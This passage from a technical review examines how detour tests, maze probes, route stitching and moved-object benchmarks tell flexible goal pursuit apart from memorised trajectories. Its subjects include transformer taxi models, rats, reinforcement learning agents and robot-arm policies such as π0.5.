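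Vafa and colleagues concluded that their models were far from recovering the street map, and that this incoherence made them break down under detours. But their control covers only random errors. A driver with a perfect map who is wrong about which corner he has reached will also attempt impossible turns, and may attempt several in a row, because each makes sense for where he thinks he is.

### The same test in Othello

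In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a move is legal only if it captures at least one of the opponent's discs. A model that is given only the list of past moves has to track the whole board to determine which moves are legal. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing models, one trained on championship games and one on synthetic games.

Without interference, the synthetic-game model and the championship model both played legal games every time. When random legal moves replaced 10 percent of their choices, 97 percent of the synthetic-game model's games remained valid, compared with 5 percent of the championship model's. When 50 percent were replaced, the figures were 99 percent and 1 percent. The models' compression scores were 0.98 and 0.00, respectively.

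The Othello result matches the taxi result, where training on varied, aimless routes also produced the more robust model. Championship players avoid most legal moves, so their games never reach most of the positions that a forced move creates. Othello also shows that a model can pass a detour test without pursuing a goal. The models were not given an outcome to reach and were not trying to win. A game counted as valid if every move was legal, so the model trained on synthetic games passed by keeping track of the board.

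### Inside the random-walk model

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) asked whether the fault lay in the large random-walk model's map or in how the model used it. They averaged the model's internal activity over many visits to each intersection to get a characteristic pattern for that intersection. To locate the taxi in a new ride, they looked for the pattern closest to the current activity. For 99.6 percent of the intersections, this gave the correct location on at least nine visits in ten.

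Vafa and colleagues had already decoded the taxi's position from this model's activity with 99 percent accuracy. That signal might not affect the model's choices, so Beckmann and colleagues changed it. With a taxi one move from its destination, they subtracted the activity pattern for its real intersection and added the pattern for another intersection next to the destination, where the taxi would need to make a different turn. In 93 percent of 200 cases, the model then made the turn that would have been right from the false position. It never made that turn without the edit, and it made it in 8 percent of cases when they added the pattern for a random intersection instead.

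The model's activity also encoded the streets. The researchers could read the exact set of legal turns from an intersection's pattern alone for 99.4 percent of intersections. To test whether the model also represents where each street leads, they injected the pattern of one intersection, fed in a turn and measured which intersection's pattern grew most. For 76.6 percent of streets, it was the pattern of the correct next intersection. In another test, they trained linear probes to predict the next intersection from the model's activity in ordinary rides. At intersections held out of the probes' training, the predictions were correct 89.2 percent of the time, including for turns the taxi did not take.

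A separate signal, which Beckmann and colleagues call the goal compass, represents the direction from the taxi to its destination. They could read the direction from it with a typical error of 18 degrees. When they set it to a false direction, the taxi drove that way. When they removed it, the taxi kept following real streets but mostly failed to arrive. Arrivals fell from 94 to 23 percent for destinations 18 to 32 moves away, and from 100 to 68 percent for those 3 to 6 moves away. About 99.5 percent of the turns stayed legal at every distance. Removing a random signal of the same size left arrivals at 94 percent for the far destinations.

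### Losing the position late in a ride

If the model's map is good, its impossible turns need another explanation. The model stores more than 4,500 intersection patterns in a space with far fewer dimensions, so the patterns overlap. The overlap does little harm while the signal for the true intersection is strong. When that signal weakens, noise can activate another intersection's pattern, and the model may make a turn that is legal there but impossible at the taxi's actual location. Many of these mix-ups have no effect, because intersections with the same exits tend to have similar patterns.

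The signal weakens most when a ride has gone on for long and the destination is still far away. Random walks seldom get far from where they start, and those in training typically started only nine moves from their destinations. Only about 0.4 percent of moments in ordinary training rides came after at least 40 moves with at least 20 still to go, compared with 32 percent in detour rides.

Beckmann and colleagues reran the harsh version of the detour test, with the least likely turn forced 75 percent of the time, on 10,000 rides. The taxi stopped at its destination in 63.6 percent of them, made an illegal move in 25.6 percent and stopped in the wrong place in 10.7 percent. The success rate is well above the original 51 percent, which apparently came from only about 100 rides, judging by its margin of error. Forced turns did no more immediate damage to the position signal than turns the model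 chose itself. Repeated forced turns caused the harm, because the least likely turn nearly always leads away from the destination. After 60 moves, the typical taxi was still about 30 moves away.

The low compression score has a similar cause. The model had the correct intersection at the end of both routes in all 146 pairs examined, including the 94 pairs that failed. A follow-up test held 60 pairs of 12-move routes constant and changed only the destination.

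| Distance to the destination (moves) | Compression score | Illegal moves per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.983 | 0.06 |
| 12–20 | 0.933 | 0.11 |
| 31–45 | 0.700 | 1.18 |
| 46–60 | 0.400 | 4.45 |
| 61–99 | 0.167 | 9.18 |

Both routes in a pair still gave the correct intersection in 99.8 percent of cases, so mistakes about the corner where they met don't explain the drop in score. Farther destinations require longer continuations, and the model loses its position along the way.

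As a more direct check, the researchers repaired the signal by adding the correct position pattern after every move. Success on the detour test rose from 63.1 to 71.9 percent, and compression rose from 0.524 to 0.691. This supports their account, but the repair removed only about a quarter of the detour failures. Either the added pattern was too weak to restore the position fully, or something else also contributes to the failures. One candidate is a signal that pushes the model to stop wherever it is, which Beckmann and colleagues found late in rides with distant destinations.

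### Three abilities in one score

To pass a detour test, the model must make legal moves, keep track of where it is and head for the destination. You can't tell from a single score which of these failed. Removing the compass impairs the model's ability to head for the destination but not its ability to make legal moves. The illegal moves late in detour rides occur mainly because the model loses track of its position, even though it still correctly represents the legal turns at each corner. A failed ride may therefore be another case of the capability confound.

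The abilities also appear at different times in training. Beckmann and colleagues trained a smaller network on the random walks and measured its abilities as it learned.

| Training step | Intersections with exact legal turns | Error of the compass | Intersections reliably located | Success on detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 87% | 25° | 9% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 19° | 71% | 29% |
| 45,000 | 99% | 19° | 98% | 60% |
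| 300,000 | 99% | 18° | 99.6% | 77% |

At step 1,500, the network had already learned a usable representation of compass direction and most of the legal turns, but it failed nearly every detour. Its success rate then rose as its position tracking improved. The legal turns are of little use without position tracking, because they differ from corner to corner.

Compression is also unreliable as a single measure, because two routes can get the same continuations when the network is equally wrong about both. At step 200 the same network scored 0.40, almost as high as at the end of training, but fewer than 2 percent of its rides stayed on real streets.

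The claim that the map is incoherent is better supported for the two models trained on shortest routes. With the same methods, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably locate only 13 and 17 percent of the intersections, and the linear readers identified the next intersection correctly for 24 and 12 percent of turns. A specially trained reader did recover the first model's current position in 92 percent of cases, so that model had information about where it was. Both models also represented the direction to the destination, with errors of 26 and 23 degrees. Their success rates on the harsh detours were still only 0.0 and 0.2 percent, which suggests that a direction to the destination is not enough when the map is this poor.

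### Whether the model plans its route

The random-walk model has a world model in the sense used here, since it represents the intersections and how turns lead from one to the next. But it may not use this knowledge to plan. A reactive policy that finds the current intersection and prefers legal turns that point toward the destination would explain most of its driving. The model might use its knowledge of where streets lead only to update its position after each turn, without ever comparing the routes ahead.

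None of the interventions rules this out. The experiment with false positions always placed the taxi one move from its destination, so the model never had to look further ahead to answer correctly. The compass gives only a direction, not a sequence of streets. Manhattan also suits a compass unusually well, because a taxi that keeps heading toward its destination on a dense grid will usually get there. A more revealing test would use trips whose only good route starts by driving away from the destination. If the model chose the right first turn on these trips more often than a compass follower that knew the same legal turns, that would be evidence of planning.

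Route length doesn't settle the question. When the researchers let the model choose turns in proportion to their probabilities, its routes averaged 3.7 times the length of the shortest route. This is roughly what a model trained to predict random walks should do, so it isn't necessarily a sign of bad planning. By the Bayes formula given earlier, the best predictor of a random walk weights each turn by how often walks that took it ended at the destination. Far from the destination, these frequencies are nearly equal, so even a perfect predictor would wander.

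Beckmann and colleagues also found an internal signal that controls how much the model wanders. Adjusting it reduced the average route length to 1.26 times the shortest route, while the share of rides that reached the destination fell from 94.7 to 88.6 percent. The model can therefore drive much more directly than it normally does, but so would a taxi that closely followed the compass direction to its destination.

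### Other training objectives

Training a transformer only to predict the next turn does little to make it keep a compact record of its position, because it can look back over the whole list of turns. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) adds a training task meant to encourage such a record. A small second network has to predict the transformer's next internal state from its present internal state and the next turn, which works only if the present state already contains whatever matters from the past. After training, the second network is no longer needed, and the transformer predicts turns as before.

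They trained four models on the random walks, each with a different objective, and forced random turns 75 percent of the time.

| What the model learns to predict | Valid rides under detours | Compression score |
|---|---|---|
| The next turn | 85% | 0.65 |
| Several coming turns, each on its own | 95% | 0.64 |
| Several coming turns jointly | 87% | 0.32 |
| The next turn and the next internal state | 95% | 0.71 |

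Next-latent prediction had the best compression score and tied for the best detour score with predicting several turns separately, which did not improve compression. Predicting the turns jointly halved the compression score but slightly improved the detour score. The two tests therefore do not measure the same quality.

The advantage of next-latent prediction also depends on the kind of detour. Beckmann and colleagues ran the harsh test on two of these models and got 77.5 percent with ordinary training and 78.5 percent with next-latent prediction. Street knowledge was still better in the second model, where linear readers got 95 percent of next intersections correct, against 82 percent in the first. Both models were smaller than the large network from 2024 but scored much higher than its 63.1 percent. Longer training may explain part of this gap, since Teoh and colleagues trained on the walks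 six times and Vafa and colleagues only once.

A better training objective helps much less when the training rides are narrow. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained on the shortest routes and forced only 1 percent of the turns. Ordinary training produced 69.2 percent valid rides. Their best variant, which predicts eight turns ahead and ties those predictions to the model's own later internal states, produced 73.3 percent, and its compression score rose from 0.108 to 0.143. Since about two-thirds of the rides contain no forced turn, even the best variant recovered from perhaps one detour in six. Changing the training rides had a far larger effect in the original experiment. With 10 percent of turns forced, a network trained on shortest routes with traffic produced 3 percent valid rides, while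 a network of the same size trained on random walks produced 100 percent.

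## New starting points and routes joined from separate records

An experimenter can start the subject somewhere new before a run, much as a forced turn moves a taxi to an unexpected corner mid-ride. Psychologists did this with the cross maze, which has four arms that meet at a junction. In training, a rat always starts in the north arm and finds food at the end of the west arm. It reaches the junction heading south, so it has to turn right. On the probe trial, the experimenter starts it in the south arm instead. Psychologists call the rat a *response learner* if it repeats its right turn and ends up in the east arm, and a *place learner* if it turns left to go back to where the food was.

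### Turns and places

In a study published in 1946, the same year as their sunburst experiment, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish used this maze to compare how quickly rats learned two tasks. All the rats started from the north on some runs and from the south on others. For one group the food stayed in one place, and for the other it moved so that the same turn always led to it. Whyte (2009) reports in *An Assessment of Response, Direction, and Place Learning by Rats* that every rat in the place group reached ten errorless runs in a row, but only three of the eight rats in the turn group did so within 72 runs. Tolman and his colleagues concluded that rats learn to head for a place more easily than they learn to make a fixed turn.

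Hugh Blodgett, a former student of Tolman's, and a colleague soon found the opposite. They trained rats from a single arm in plain surroundings, with a reflective disc as the only landmark. When they moved the disc to the other side of the room, most of the rats ignored it and made their usual turn. Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, points out that the disc was a poor test of place learning, because a rat could have followed it just by running toward it. Later versions of the test therefore kept the landmarks in place and moved the starting point.

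Packard and McGaugh (1996) showed that a rat can change strategy. They gave rats 28 training runs from one arm, a probe from the opposite arm, 28 more training runs and a second probe. Most control rats went to the trained place on the first probe and repeated the trained turn on the second. In other rats, the experimenters used a local anesthetic to silence either the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus. Silencing the hippocampus blocked the place choice on the first probe but left the later turning habit intact. Silencing the caudate nucleus affected the turning habit but not the place choice. A rat can therefore have both kinds of knowledge at once, and its choice on a probe shows only which one it is using.

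Chang and Gold (2003) found an even earlier switch. They tested six rats after every 20 training runs, and five went to the place on the first probe. On each of the four later probes, most repeated the turn. The later probes are weaker evidence than the first because the rats had already started from the new arm.

The preferred strategy also depends on the room and on stress. Goodman reports that rats learn places faster in a room full of landmarks and learn turns faster in a bare one. Stressors such as the smell of a predator push rats toward turns. A probe at one stage of training, in one kind of room, can therefore mislead us about what the animal can do. The same caution applies to models, although training may change them in the opposite direction. The longer Beckmann and colleagues trained their small taxi network, the more often it recovered from forced turns.

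### A place or a compass direction

The 1946 study also failed to separate place from direction. Rats in the place group had to leave the junction in the same compass direction from both starting arms, so a rat could succeed by always heading west. Blodgett, McCutchan and Mathews separated the two in 1949 by sliding the whole maze sideways between runs. The food stayed at one spot in the room, which was sometimes to the left of the junction and sometimes to the right. Rats that could rely only on place made the most errors, and groups that could rely on a constant direction made the fewest. When Skinner and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2003, most of the place rats never reached the target of 18 correct runs out of 20.

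These rats may not have noticed that the maze had moved, since the views from the two positions overlapped a great deal. Brain recordings also show that when experimenters slide an apparatus by 33 to 120 centimeters, most place cells keep firing at the same spot on the apparatus. When Skinner and colleagues rotated the maze instead of sliding it, rats learned the place task as quickly as the others. Whyte found the same pattern in a water maze, where rats struggled after a sideways shift but coped with a rotation. A subject that can't tell that its starting point has changed lacks the information it needs, so its failure reveals little about its goals. A model that receives coordinates will detect any new start, but one that receives only a camera image might not.

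A rat that always heads west fails when the food is to the east. It has learned something simpler than the taxi model's goal compass, which adjusts to the starting point.

### Familiar room, familiar request, new combination

A new starting point can expose trajectory replay but not a reactive policy, as the start in room B showed. The cross maze has the same limit, because a rat that has learned "at the junction, head for the window" will find the food from either starting arm without planning a route.

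Asking for H from S is harder. The records include S as a room and H as a request, but the only record labeled H starts in C. For a move from S to B, the Bayes formula from the first section multiplies the habit by p(H | S, B) and divides by p(H | S). Both probabilities are zero because no record that passes through S ends in H, so the result is undefined. The records therefore don't constrain what a network predicts here, and its answer depends on how it extrapolates from other combinations of room and request.

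The records do contain a solution, in two pieces. One walker went from S through B to C, and another went from C to H. *Stitching* means reaching a goal by joining parts of separate trajectories, none of which covers the whole route. Researchers also use the word for related abilities, such as finding a good route that is rare in the data. The narrower meaning matters here because it requires a combination of state and goal that copying could not supply.

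### Two distributions of state and goal

Ghugare and colleagues turned this idea into a formal definition. They assume that several walkers made the records. Walker h has its own policy β_h(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s, and keeps to it for a whole trajectory. A training example pairs a state s with a goal g that the same walker reached later, so the pairs follow the distribution

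Σ_h p(h) × p_h(s) × p_h(g | s).

Here p(h) is the share of the records that walker h made, p_h(s) measures how often that walker visits s, and p_h(g | s) measures how often it goes on from s to g. The full version also applies a discount, which gives less weight to visits further in the future.

For the test, they imagine one walker who follows the average of all the others:

β(a | s) = Σ_h β_h(a | s) × p(h | s).

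In each state, this walker picks one of the recorded walkers who pass through that state and copies that walker's next move, then picks again in the next state. The test pairs are the states and goals that this walker connects, with the distribution p_β(s) × p_β(g | s). A model stitches in this sense if it succeeds about as often on the test pairs as on the training pairs.

In the six-room example without the discount, the average walker in S goes to B half of the time and from there to C. In C, it has a one-half chance of copying the walker who went to H. It therefore gets from S to H in a quarter of its attempts, while this pair has a probability of zero in the training distribution.

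Both distributions visit each room equally often, so a tester who checks only that every room and every goal appears in the training data will miss the difference between them. A third of the recorded walks reach H, and so do a third of the average walker's, if it starts in S and C as often as the recorded walks do. But all of the recorded walks to H begin in C, while half of the average walker's walks to H begin in S.

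It also explains why more data of the same kind may not help. A million more copies of the three records would still contain no walk from S to H. The usual guarantees for supervised learning cover new examples drawn from the training distribution, and the pair of S and H isn't in that distribution. A network might still give the right answer, but nothing in the training objective makes it do so.

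By this standard, the path-finding example of Chen and colleagues probably did not require stitching. It used 1,000 random walks over only 20 points, so nearly every point must have appeared in some walk that later reached the goal. The model produced new paths, but they probably contained no pair of state and goal that was absent from the walks.

### Mazes without the answers

Ghugare and colleagues built new datasets that contain none of the start-goal pairs used in testing. They divided mazes of three sizes into regions that overlap only slightly, and kept each recorded trajectory inside one region. At test time, the model had to start in one region and reach a goal in another. One set of tasks used a rolling ball, and the other used a simulated four-legged robot called the ant.

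The researchers also removed a cue found in the standard mazes, where the direction of movement depended largely on location. In the top corridor of the smallest maze, for instance, the recorded walker always moved right, so a network could learn to go right there and pass through the corridor correctly whatever the goal was. In the new data, walkers crossed each corridor in both directions, depending on where they were going.

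The Decision Transformer, modified to take goals instead of scores, and the two-layer network of Emmons and colleagues both struggled on the new pairs. Training the Decision Transformer on ten million steps of the ball data, ten times the original amount, barely helped, and adding layers had no effect. This fits the argument about distributions, but the standard version of the transformer had only three layers, so the result doesn't show how a far larger one would perform.

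To find out why the models sometimes succeeded, the researchers trained the Decision Transformer ten times on each of four tiny datasets and tested it on one pair that no record contained. The datasets came from worlds with five or seven states and two possible actions.

| World | First move predictable from the starting state alone | Runs that solved the new pair |
|---|---|---|
| Five states | Yes | 3 of 10 |
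| Five states | No | 0 of 10 |
| Seven states | Yes | 10 of 10 |
| Seven states | No | 0 of 10 |

The successful networks ignored the requested goal and always made the same move from the starting state, which happened to be the correct one. In the first five-state world, the seven failed networks did the opposite and based their move on the goal alone. The researchers confirmed both patterns by changing the input that each network seemed to ignore and finding that the move stayed the same. Any stitching test needs this check, because a model that takes the right first step toward H has not stitched routes together if it takes the same step when asked for a goal in the other direction.

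### Adding the missing pairs

As a remedy, Ghugare and colleagues propose adding new pairs of states and goals to the training data. This is a form of *data augmentation*, which means making extra training examples by altering existing ones. A program takes an example with state s, action a and goal g, and looks for a state w close to g, usually in another trajectory. It then picks a state that comes after w in the same trajectory as the new goal. The action stays the same, on the assumption that an action leading to g also leads to w and then to the new goal.

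In the six rooms, the record S-B-C-G yields the example "in S, goal C, go to B." The record C-H leads from C to H, so the program can replace goal C with H and store "in S, goal H, go to B." The network then trains on the same start and goal that it would face in the test.

The program made this swap for half of the training examples. Success rose on five of the six ball and ant tasks for both kinds of network. The researchers also ran four tasks with images as input. The two-layer network improved on all four, and the Decision Transformer improved on three. The largest gain across all ten tasks was a factor of 2.5.

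The method depends on a good measure of closeness. The program groups states by straight-line distance, so two points on either side of a wall can count as close even if the walk between them is long. Lei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization*, plotted routes from a Decision Transformer trained this way and found that the routes often ran through walls. They attribute this to states being paired with goals that can't be reached from them.

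### Asking for the most likely route

Lei and colleagues leave the goals unchanged and give the model an additional input. One network estimates Q(s, a, g), the probability of reaching goal g later after taking action a in state s, under the recorded behavior. The model then trains on the state, the goal and this estimate together, so it learns which actions go with high estimates and which with low ones. It also learns to predict the highest Q that the data support for a given state and goal. For this it uses a lopsided error measure,

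|m − 1(ΔQ < 0)| × ΔQ²,

where ΔQ is the recorded estimate minus the prediction, and 1(ΔQ < 0) equals 1 when the prediction is too high and 0 otherwise. With m = 0.5, errors in both directions cost the same and the prediction settles at the average. As m approaches 1, predicting too low costs far more, and the prediction moves up to the maximum. At test time, the model feeds this predicted maximum back to itself as part of the request.

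On the mazes of Ghugare and colleagues, the method improved both the Decision Transformer and the two-layer network on every ball and ant task, and it beat data augmentation on all the ball mazes. The reason the method stitches is less clear. In a small example much like the six rooms, Lei and colleagues assign a probability of one half to the correct first move and zero to the wrong one. One half is the figure for the average walker, who can switch between records. But the estimating network trains on goals from the same trajectory as the state, and a perfect fit to such data would give zero for both moves, since no record continues from that start to that goal. The useful estimates must therefore come at least partly from the network generalizing between similar states. That may work well in a maze where thousands of trajectories pass close to each other, and badly where trajectories overlap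 little.

### Is temporal-difference learning the gold standard?

*Temporal-difference learning*, the backward passing of estimates in conventional reinforcement learning, has a built-in way of joining records. In the six rooms, it first finds that H is one move from C. The estimate for B then rises because B leads to C, and the estimate for S rises because S leads to B, even if no single run went from S to H. *Monte Carlo learning* uses only what followed in the same run, so without such a run S would never get credit for H.

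This picture assumes that trajectories meet in exactly the same state. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* that they seldom do outside small grids. Paths are less likely to cross in spaces with more dimensions. To join trajectories that don't meet, temporal-difference learning needs a network that treats similar states alike, which might help Monte Carlo learning too.

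One test of whether agents can join routes from separate records used a grid world where an agent carries boxes to target squares. In one task, the agent practiced moving boxes from one quarter of the board to a neighboring quarter, and was then tested on moving them to the diagonal quarter. With one box, a temporal-difference method succeeded almost every time, while two Monte Carlo methods did much worse on the test than in training. The temporal-difference method scored zero on the test when there were four boxes.

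The researchers trace many of these failures to unfamiliar boards. If the agent drops one box in the halfway quarter and carries another straight on, it creates an arrangement it never saw in training. It may have learned both halves of the route and still not know how to act from this arrangement, which is a case of the capability confound. The researchers therefore distinguish *closed* tests, where a solution can stay within states seen in training, from *open* tests, where it is likely to leave them, and only closed tests measure stitching by itself.

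In their second task, which is closed, one or more boxes already stand on their targets during practice, but none do in the test. A Monte Carlo method still did well after practice with three boxes out of four. In the version with two boxes out of three, every method generalized well except one Monte Carlo variant, an exception the researchers attributed to poor exploration. Enlarging the network that estimates values narrowed the gap for both types of learning, and by more than switching from one type to the other.

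These results count against the view that stitching requires temporal-difference learning. But the second task may be easier than it looks, because once the agent has placed the first box, it faces a problem just like those it practiced. A reactive rule such as "carry the nearest loose box to an empty target" would solve both versions without joining any routes. The diagonal task is closer to the request for H from S, and the Monte Carlo methods struggled with it even when there was only one box.

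The results on network size do not contradict those of Ghugare and colleagues either, because the training differed. The box-moving agents collected 500 million steps of their own experience and learned values from it. An outcome-conditioned model learns from fixed records and is not trained to identify the best action.

### Scores higher than any on record

When a model is given a target score, the equivalent of asking it to get from S to H is asking for a score that no single record achieved but that combining records could. This differs from asking for an impossible score, such as one that would require getting from S to G in a single step, because no response to that request would be correct.

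Ghugare and colleagues credit a 2022 study of score-conditioned training by Brandfonbrener and colleagues with an example in which the method fails to stitch. They then built a test with two keys in a simulated room. Each key is worth one point, and only one is collected in each recorded episode. The model sees the room from a first-person view and is asked to score two points. The records contain all the information about where the keys are, but no action in them is labeled with a score of 2. Augmentation improved the two-layer network on this task too.

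To pass such a test, a network has to score higher than the best record, and by more than luck would explain where outcomes depend on chance. A rising score is not enough, because a network could produce the effect that Chen and colleagues saw in Seaquest just by learning that larger numbers go with better play and extending the trend a little.

Some newer methods avoid requests beyond the data. One of them, Reinformer, predicts the highest score that the records support from the present state and requests that score. Lei and colleagues adapted their method to scores and compared it with Reinformer on the standard ant mazes. The table shows their results, averaged over the two datasets for each maze size. IQL is a temporal-difference method.

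| Maze | Decision Transformer | Reinformer | Lei and colleagues | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 62.5 | 75.1 | 73.7 | 81.8 |
| Medium | 0.7 | 11.9 | 50.4 | 81.0 |
| Large | 0.0 | 0.4 | 34.2 | 53.3 |

Requesting the best supported score is evidently not enough in the larger mazes. Lei and colleagues attribute their advantage to the label. The return-to-go describes how one particular episode ended, so a good first half gets a poor label if the second half went wrong. Their estimate is meant to reflect what could follow from an action. However, most of the test pairs in these standard mazes already appeared in training, so missing pairs alone can't explain the Decision Transformer's near-zero scores, nor can stitching alone explain the gains over it. The figures are each method's best scores during training, so they somewhat overstate how well the final versions perform.

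### Flexibility or wider coverage

A model trained on augmented data can follow a route that no recorded walker took. It succeeds because the program that prepared the data had already joined the records, and the network learned the result. "In S, goal H" is now a training example, so a reactive policy can look it up. The first condition of a fair test is that the solution must be absent from training, so the probe is no longer valid for this model.

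The same objection applies to temporal-difference learning, which also joins the records during training and can leave behind a simple rule for each state and goal. Hull's explanation of Maier's rats also placed the joining before the test. In all of these cases, a correct first move does not show that the subject worked out the route during the test.

Closing the door between S and B would help separate the explanations. Suppose the model is then placed in S and asked to reach H. The augmented policy has learned only to go to B for this request. A planner that knows the door is closed and the others open both ways would go through A, G and C instead.

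Ghugare and colleagues show mathematically that changing a goal once corresponds roughly to switching walkers once on the way, which suggests another test. Some routes need two switches because they run through three separate records. A tester could augment the data with single joins only, check that no example contains the start-goal pairs that need two, and then request those pairs. If the model solved them more often than a copy trained without augmentation, and its first move changed with the request, it would have learned something about joining routes that extends beyond the joins it was given, because wider coverage alone would not explain the result.

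A robot that can reach any shelf from any door is more useful than one that knows a few fixed routes, even if its training data covered every pair. It also meets, to some degree, the working definition of having a goal, because it reaches the same outcome from many starting points. How far this flexibility extends depends on which pairs the person who prepared the data included, and a user who doesn't know them can't predict where it will end.

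## Moved, swapped and missing targets

A robot model told to pick up the salad dressing has to use its cameras to find the bottle. If the bottle stood in the same spot in every training record, reaching for the bottle and reaching for that spot are the same movement, so the model can't learn from those records which of the two it should do.

Moving the bottle distinguishes flexible goal pursuit from reuse of a memorized trajectory, because only the bottle's position changes while the arm's starting position, the room and the request stay familiar. The arm may go to the bottle's new position, return to the old one, or go to an object that used to be near the bottle. The test is fair as long as the cameras show the new position and the arm can reach it.

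### A benchmark that memory could pass

LIBERO, the set of simulated robot-arm tasks on which Lian and colleagues hid the instruction, long lacked such a test. It has 50 demonstrations of each task in almost the same layout, and its standard test repeats the training tasks with shifts too slight for a viewer to notice. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes larger changes by restyling the objects, moving them, rewording the instruction, asking for a different task or changing the surroundings.

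The tests covered OpenVLA and two models from Physical Intelligence, π0 and π0.5. Models that had scored above 90 percent on the standard test scored zero on some of the new ones. When objects swapped places, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded. π0.5 succeeded in 38 percent of runs in the Goal part and in 8 to 20 percent in the other three parts, according to the leaderboard figures that Singh and Kanjilal reproduce in *RageVLA* (2026). Restyled objects and reworded instructions lowered scores far less, and most of those scores stayed above 90 percent. The familiar movement is still correct after either change, so a model that only repeats it will pass.

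Zhou and colleagues also moved the target by increasing distances. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the target was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, and that of π0.5 fell to zero at roughly 0.4. The paper does not define the unit, but Singh and Kanjilal worked out from the released files that 0.1 units are 7 cm, so the limits are about 14 and 28 cm. They then repeated the test with π0.5. Along one axis of the table, it succeeded in 91 percent of runs at 7 cm, 60 percent at 14 cm, 11 percent at 28 cm and none at 35 cm. A fixed sequence of arm positions could not grasp a bottle 14 cm from its usual place, so π0.5 must adjust its movement to some extent.

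### An absent bottle and a meaningless request

Zhou and colleagues also removed the salad dressing from the table. The arm still moved to where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on empty air. When they put alphabet soup in its place, the arm grasped the soup. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx" or a string of random letters, the arm made nearly the same movement as before and reached for the dressing.

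Removing the target or scrambling the instruction is more diagnostic than measuring a drop in the success rate. A robot that fails to deliver a moved bottle may not have seen it, may have gripped it badly from the new angle or may have dropped it on the way. When the bottle is gone, success is impossible, and the tester only has to watch where the arm goes. If it reaches for the empty spot, the destination must come from training, because nothing in view would prompt that movement. If the robot moves the same way when given a scrambled instruction, which specifies no outcome, it probably wasn't using the real instruction to choose its movement either.

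Zhou and colleagues present these results as qualitative examples, without counts, and the scrambled instruction is weaker evidence than it seems. The salad dressing task belongs to the Object part of LIBERO, where Lian and colleagues' model did just as well without any instruction because the scene alone identifies the task. Scrambling the instruction in the Goal part, where the scene doesn't identify the task, would be a more informative test.

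The empty grasp also has a weakness as evidence, because the model has no action that means "it isn't there" and its training included no examples of declining. If it has to output some movement, the usual one is a reasonable default. Going to the usual place can even be sensible when the view is poor, just as a person sent for milk opens the fridge without seeing the milk first. Closing the gripper on nothing is harder to explain this way.

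Later benchmarks allow a model to decline a task. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) lists a missing object among the cases in which a robot should abstain. *VLN-NF* (2026) lets robots that search rooms answer NOT-FOUND, and reports that simply adding this answer to an existing system can make it give up too early. A correct refusal therefore doesn't prove that the robot looked. A robot that can't do anything would also appear to refuse every impossible task, so *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) pairs each impossible task with a possible one that starts from the same state. It counts a refusal only if the model can do the possible task and doesn't make that task's movements when given the impossible one.

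### Scene or instruction

A robot arm might return to an object's old spot because the scene looks familiar or because it has learned to associate the instruction with that spot. Swapping the objects can't separate these explanations, since both send the arm to the same place. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) added a second test in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, in which the scene stays as it was in training but the instruction names another object in it. They recorded where the gripper first closed, so a later slip would not affect the result.

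| What determines the reach | Objects swapped, same instruction | Same scene, another object requested |
|---|---|---|
| The familiar scene | Old place of the requested object | Place used in this scene's original task |
| A place remembered from the instruction | Old place of the requested object | Place where the new object stood in its own training task |
| The object in view | Its present position | Its present position |

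Zhang and colleagues tested six models on five tasks. After the swap, five of the models closed the gripper almost only at the old place, while π0.5 reached the moved object in 42 of 200 runs. In the second test, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to the place used in the scene's original task, whatever the instruction. π0, its variant π0-FAST and, in most runs, π0.5 went to where the newly requested object had stood in its own training task, although the cameras showed it somewhere else. For these three models, the instruction changed which remembered place they went to.

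π0.5 seems to have located the object all the same. The researchers measured attention, the weight that the network gives to each part of its input. The words for a moved object drew on the image at its new position 6.4 times as strongly as on the average part of the image. In π0 they showed hardly any preference.

To test whether this information affects the arm, Zhang and colleagues blocked, one at a time, two routes by which the instruction influences the action in π0.5, one through the processing of the image and one direct. They counted reaches more strictly here, which left 29 in 200 runs. Blocking the route through the image reduced them to 0, and blocking the direct route raised them to 64. In the original scenes, the model still reached the object in 199 of 200 runs with the direct route blocked. Both routes lead to the same action when the object is in its usual place, so training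 never forced the network to rely on one over the other.

The researchers then changed the balance without retraining the model. π0.5 produces a movement by starting from random numbers and repeatedly adding a predicted correction v. They replaced v with

v + 5v_g − v_d,

where v_g is the part of v that disappears when they block the route through the image, and v_d the part that disappears when they block the direct route. In the Object part with swapped objects, the share of runs in which the arm reached the target rose from 22.0 to 52.6 percent, and full success rose from 16.6 to 40.8 percent. Reaches for the milk went from 0 to 46 in 50 runs. Reaches for the barbecue sauce did not improve, and for that object the network's attention had hardly distinguished the right bottle from the others.

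The arm can therefore return to the old spot whether or not the model is able to find the target, so returning there is weak evidence that the model cannot find it. But the unmodified π0.5 usually does return, so it mostly fails this test under the working definition, which is based on how behavior adjusts.

### Following the wrong object

Returning to the old place need not mean replaying a trajectory, either. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) labeled what π0.5 did in 381 runs with changed scenes or instructions. In 69 percent of runs, it did something familiar, usually the scene's original task (52 percent of all runs) and sometimes another task from training (15 percent) or a mixture. It did or nearly did what the change required in 27 percent, and its movements were incoherent in only 4 percent.

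In nine of the runs, the researchers swapped the target with another object and shifted that object by 10 cm, so that it stood near the target's old position. The arm went to the wrong object all nine times, whereas a stored sequence of movements would have ended at the old position. Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures on their benchmark to rote memory of action sequences, but that is too strong for π0.5. It behaves more like a reactive policy that selects a familiar task and then steers by sight toward whatever is near the expected place. If nothing were there, such a policy might still close the gripper on empty air.

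### Training on moved objects

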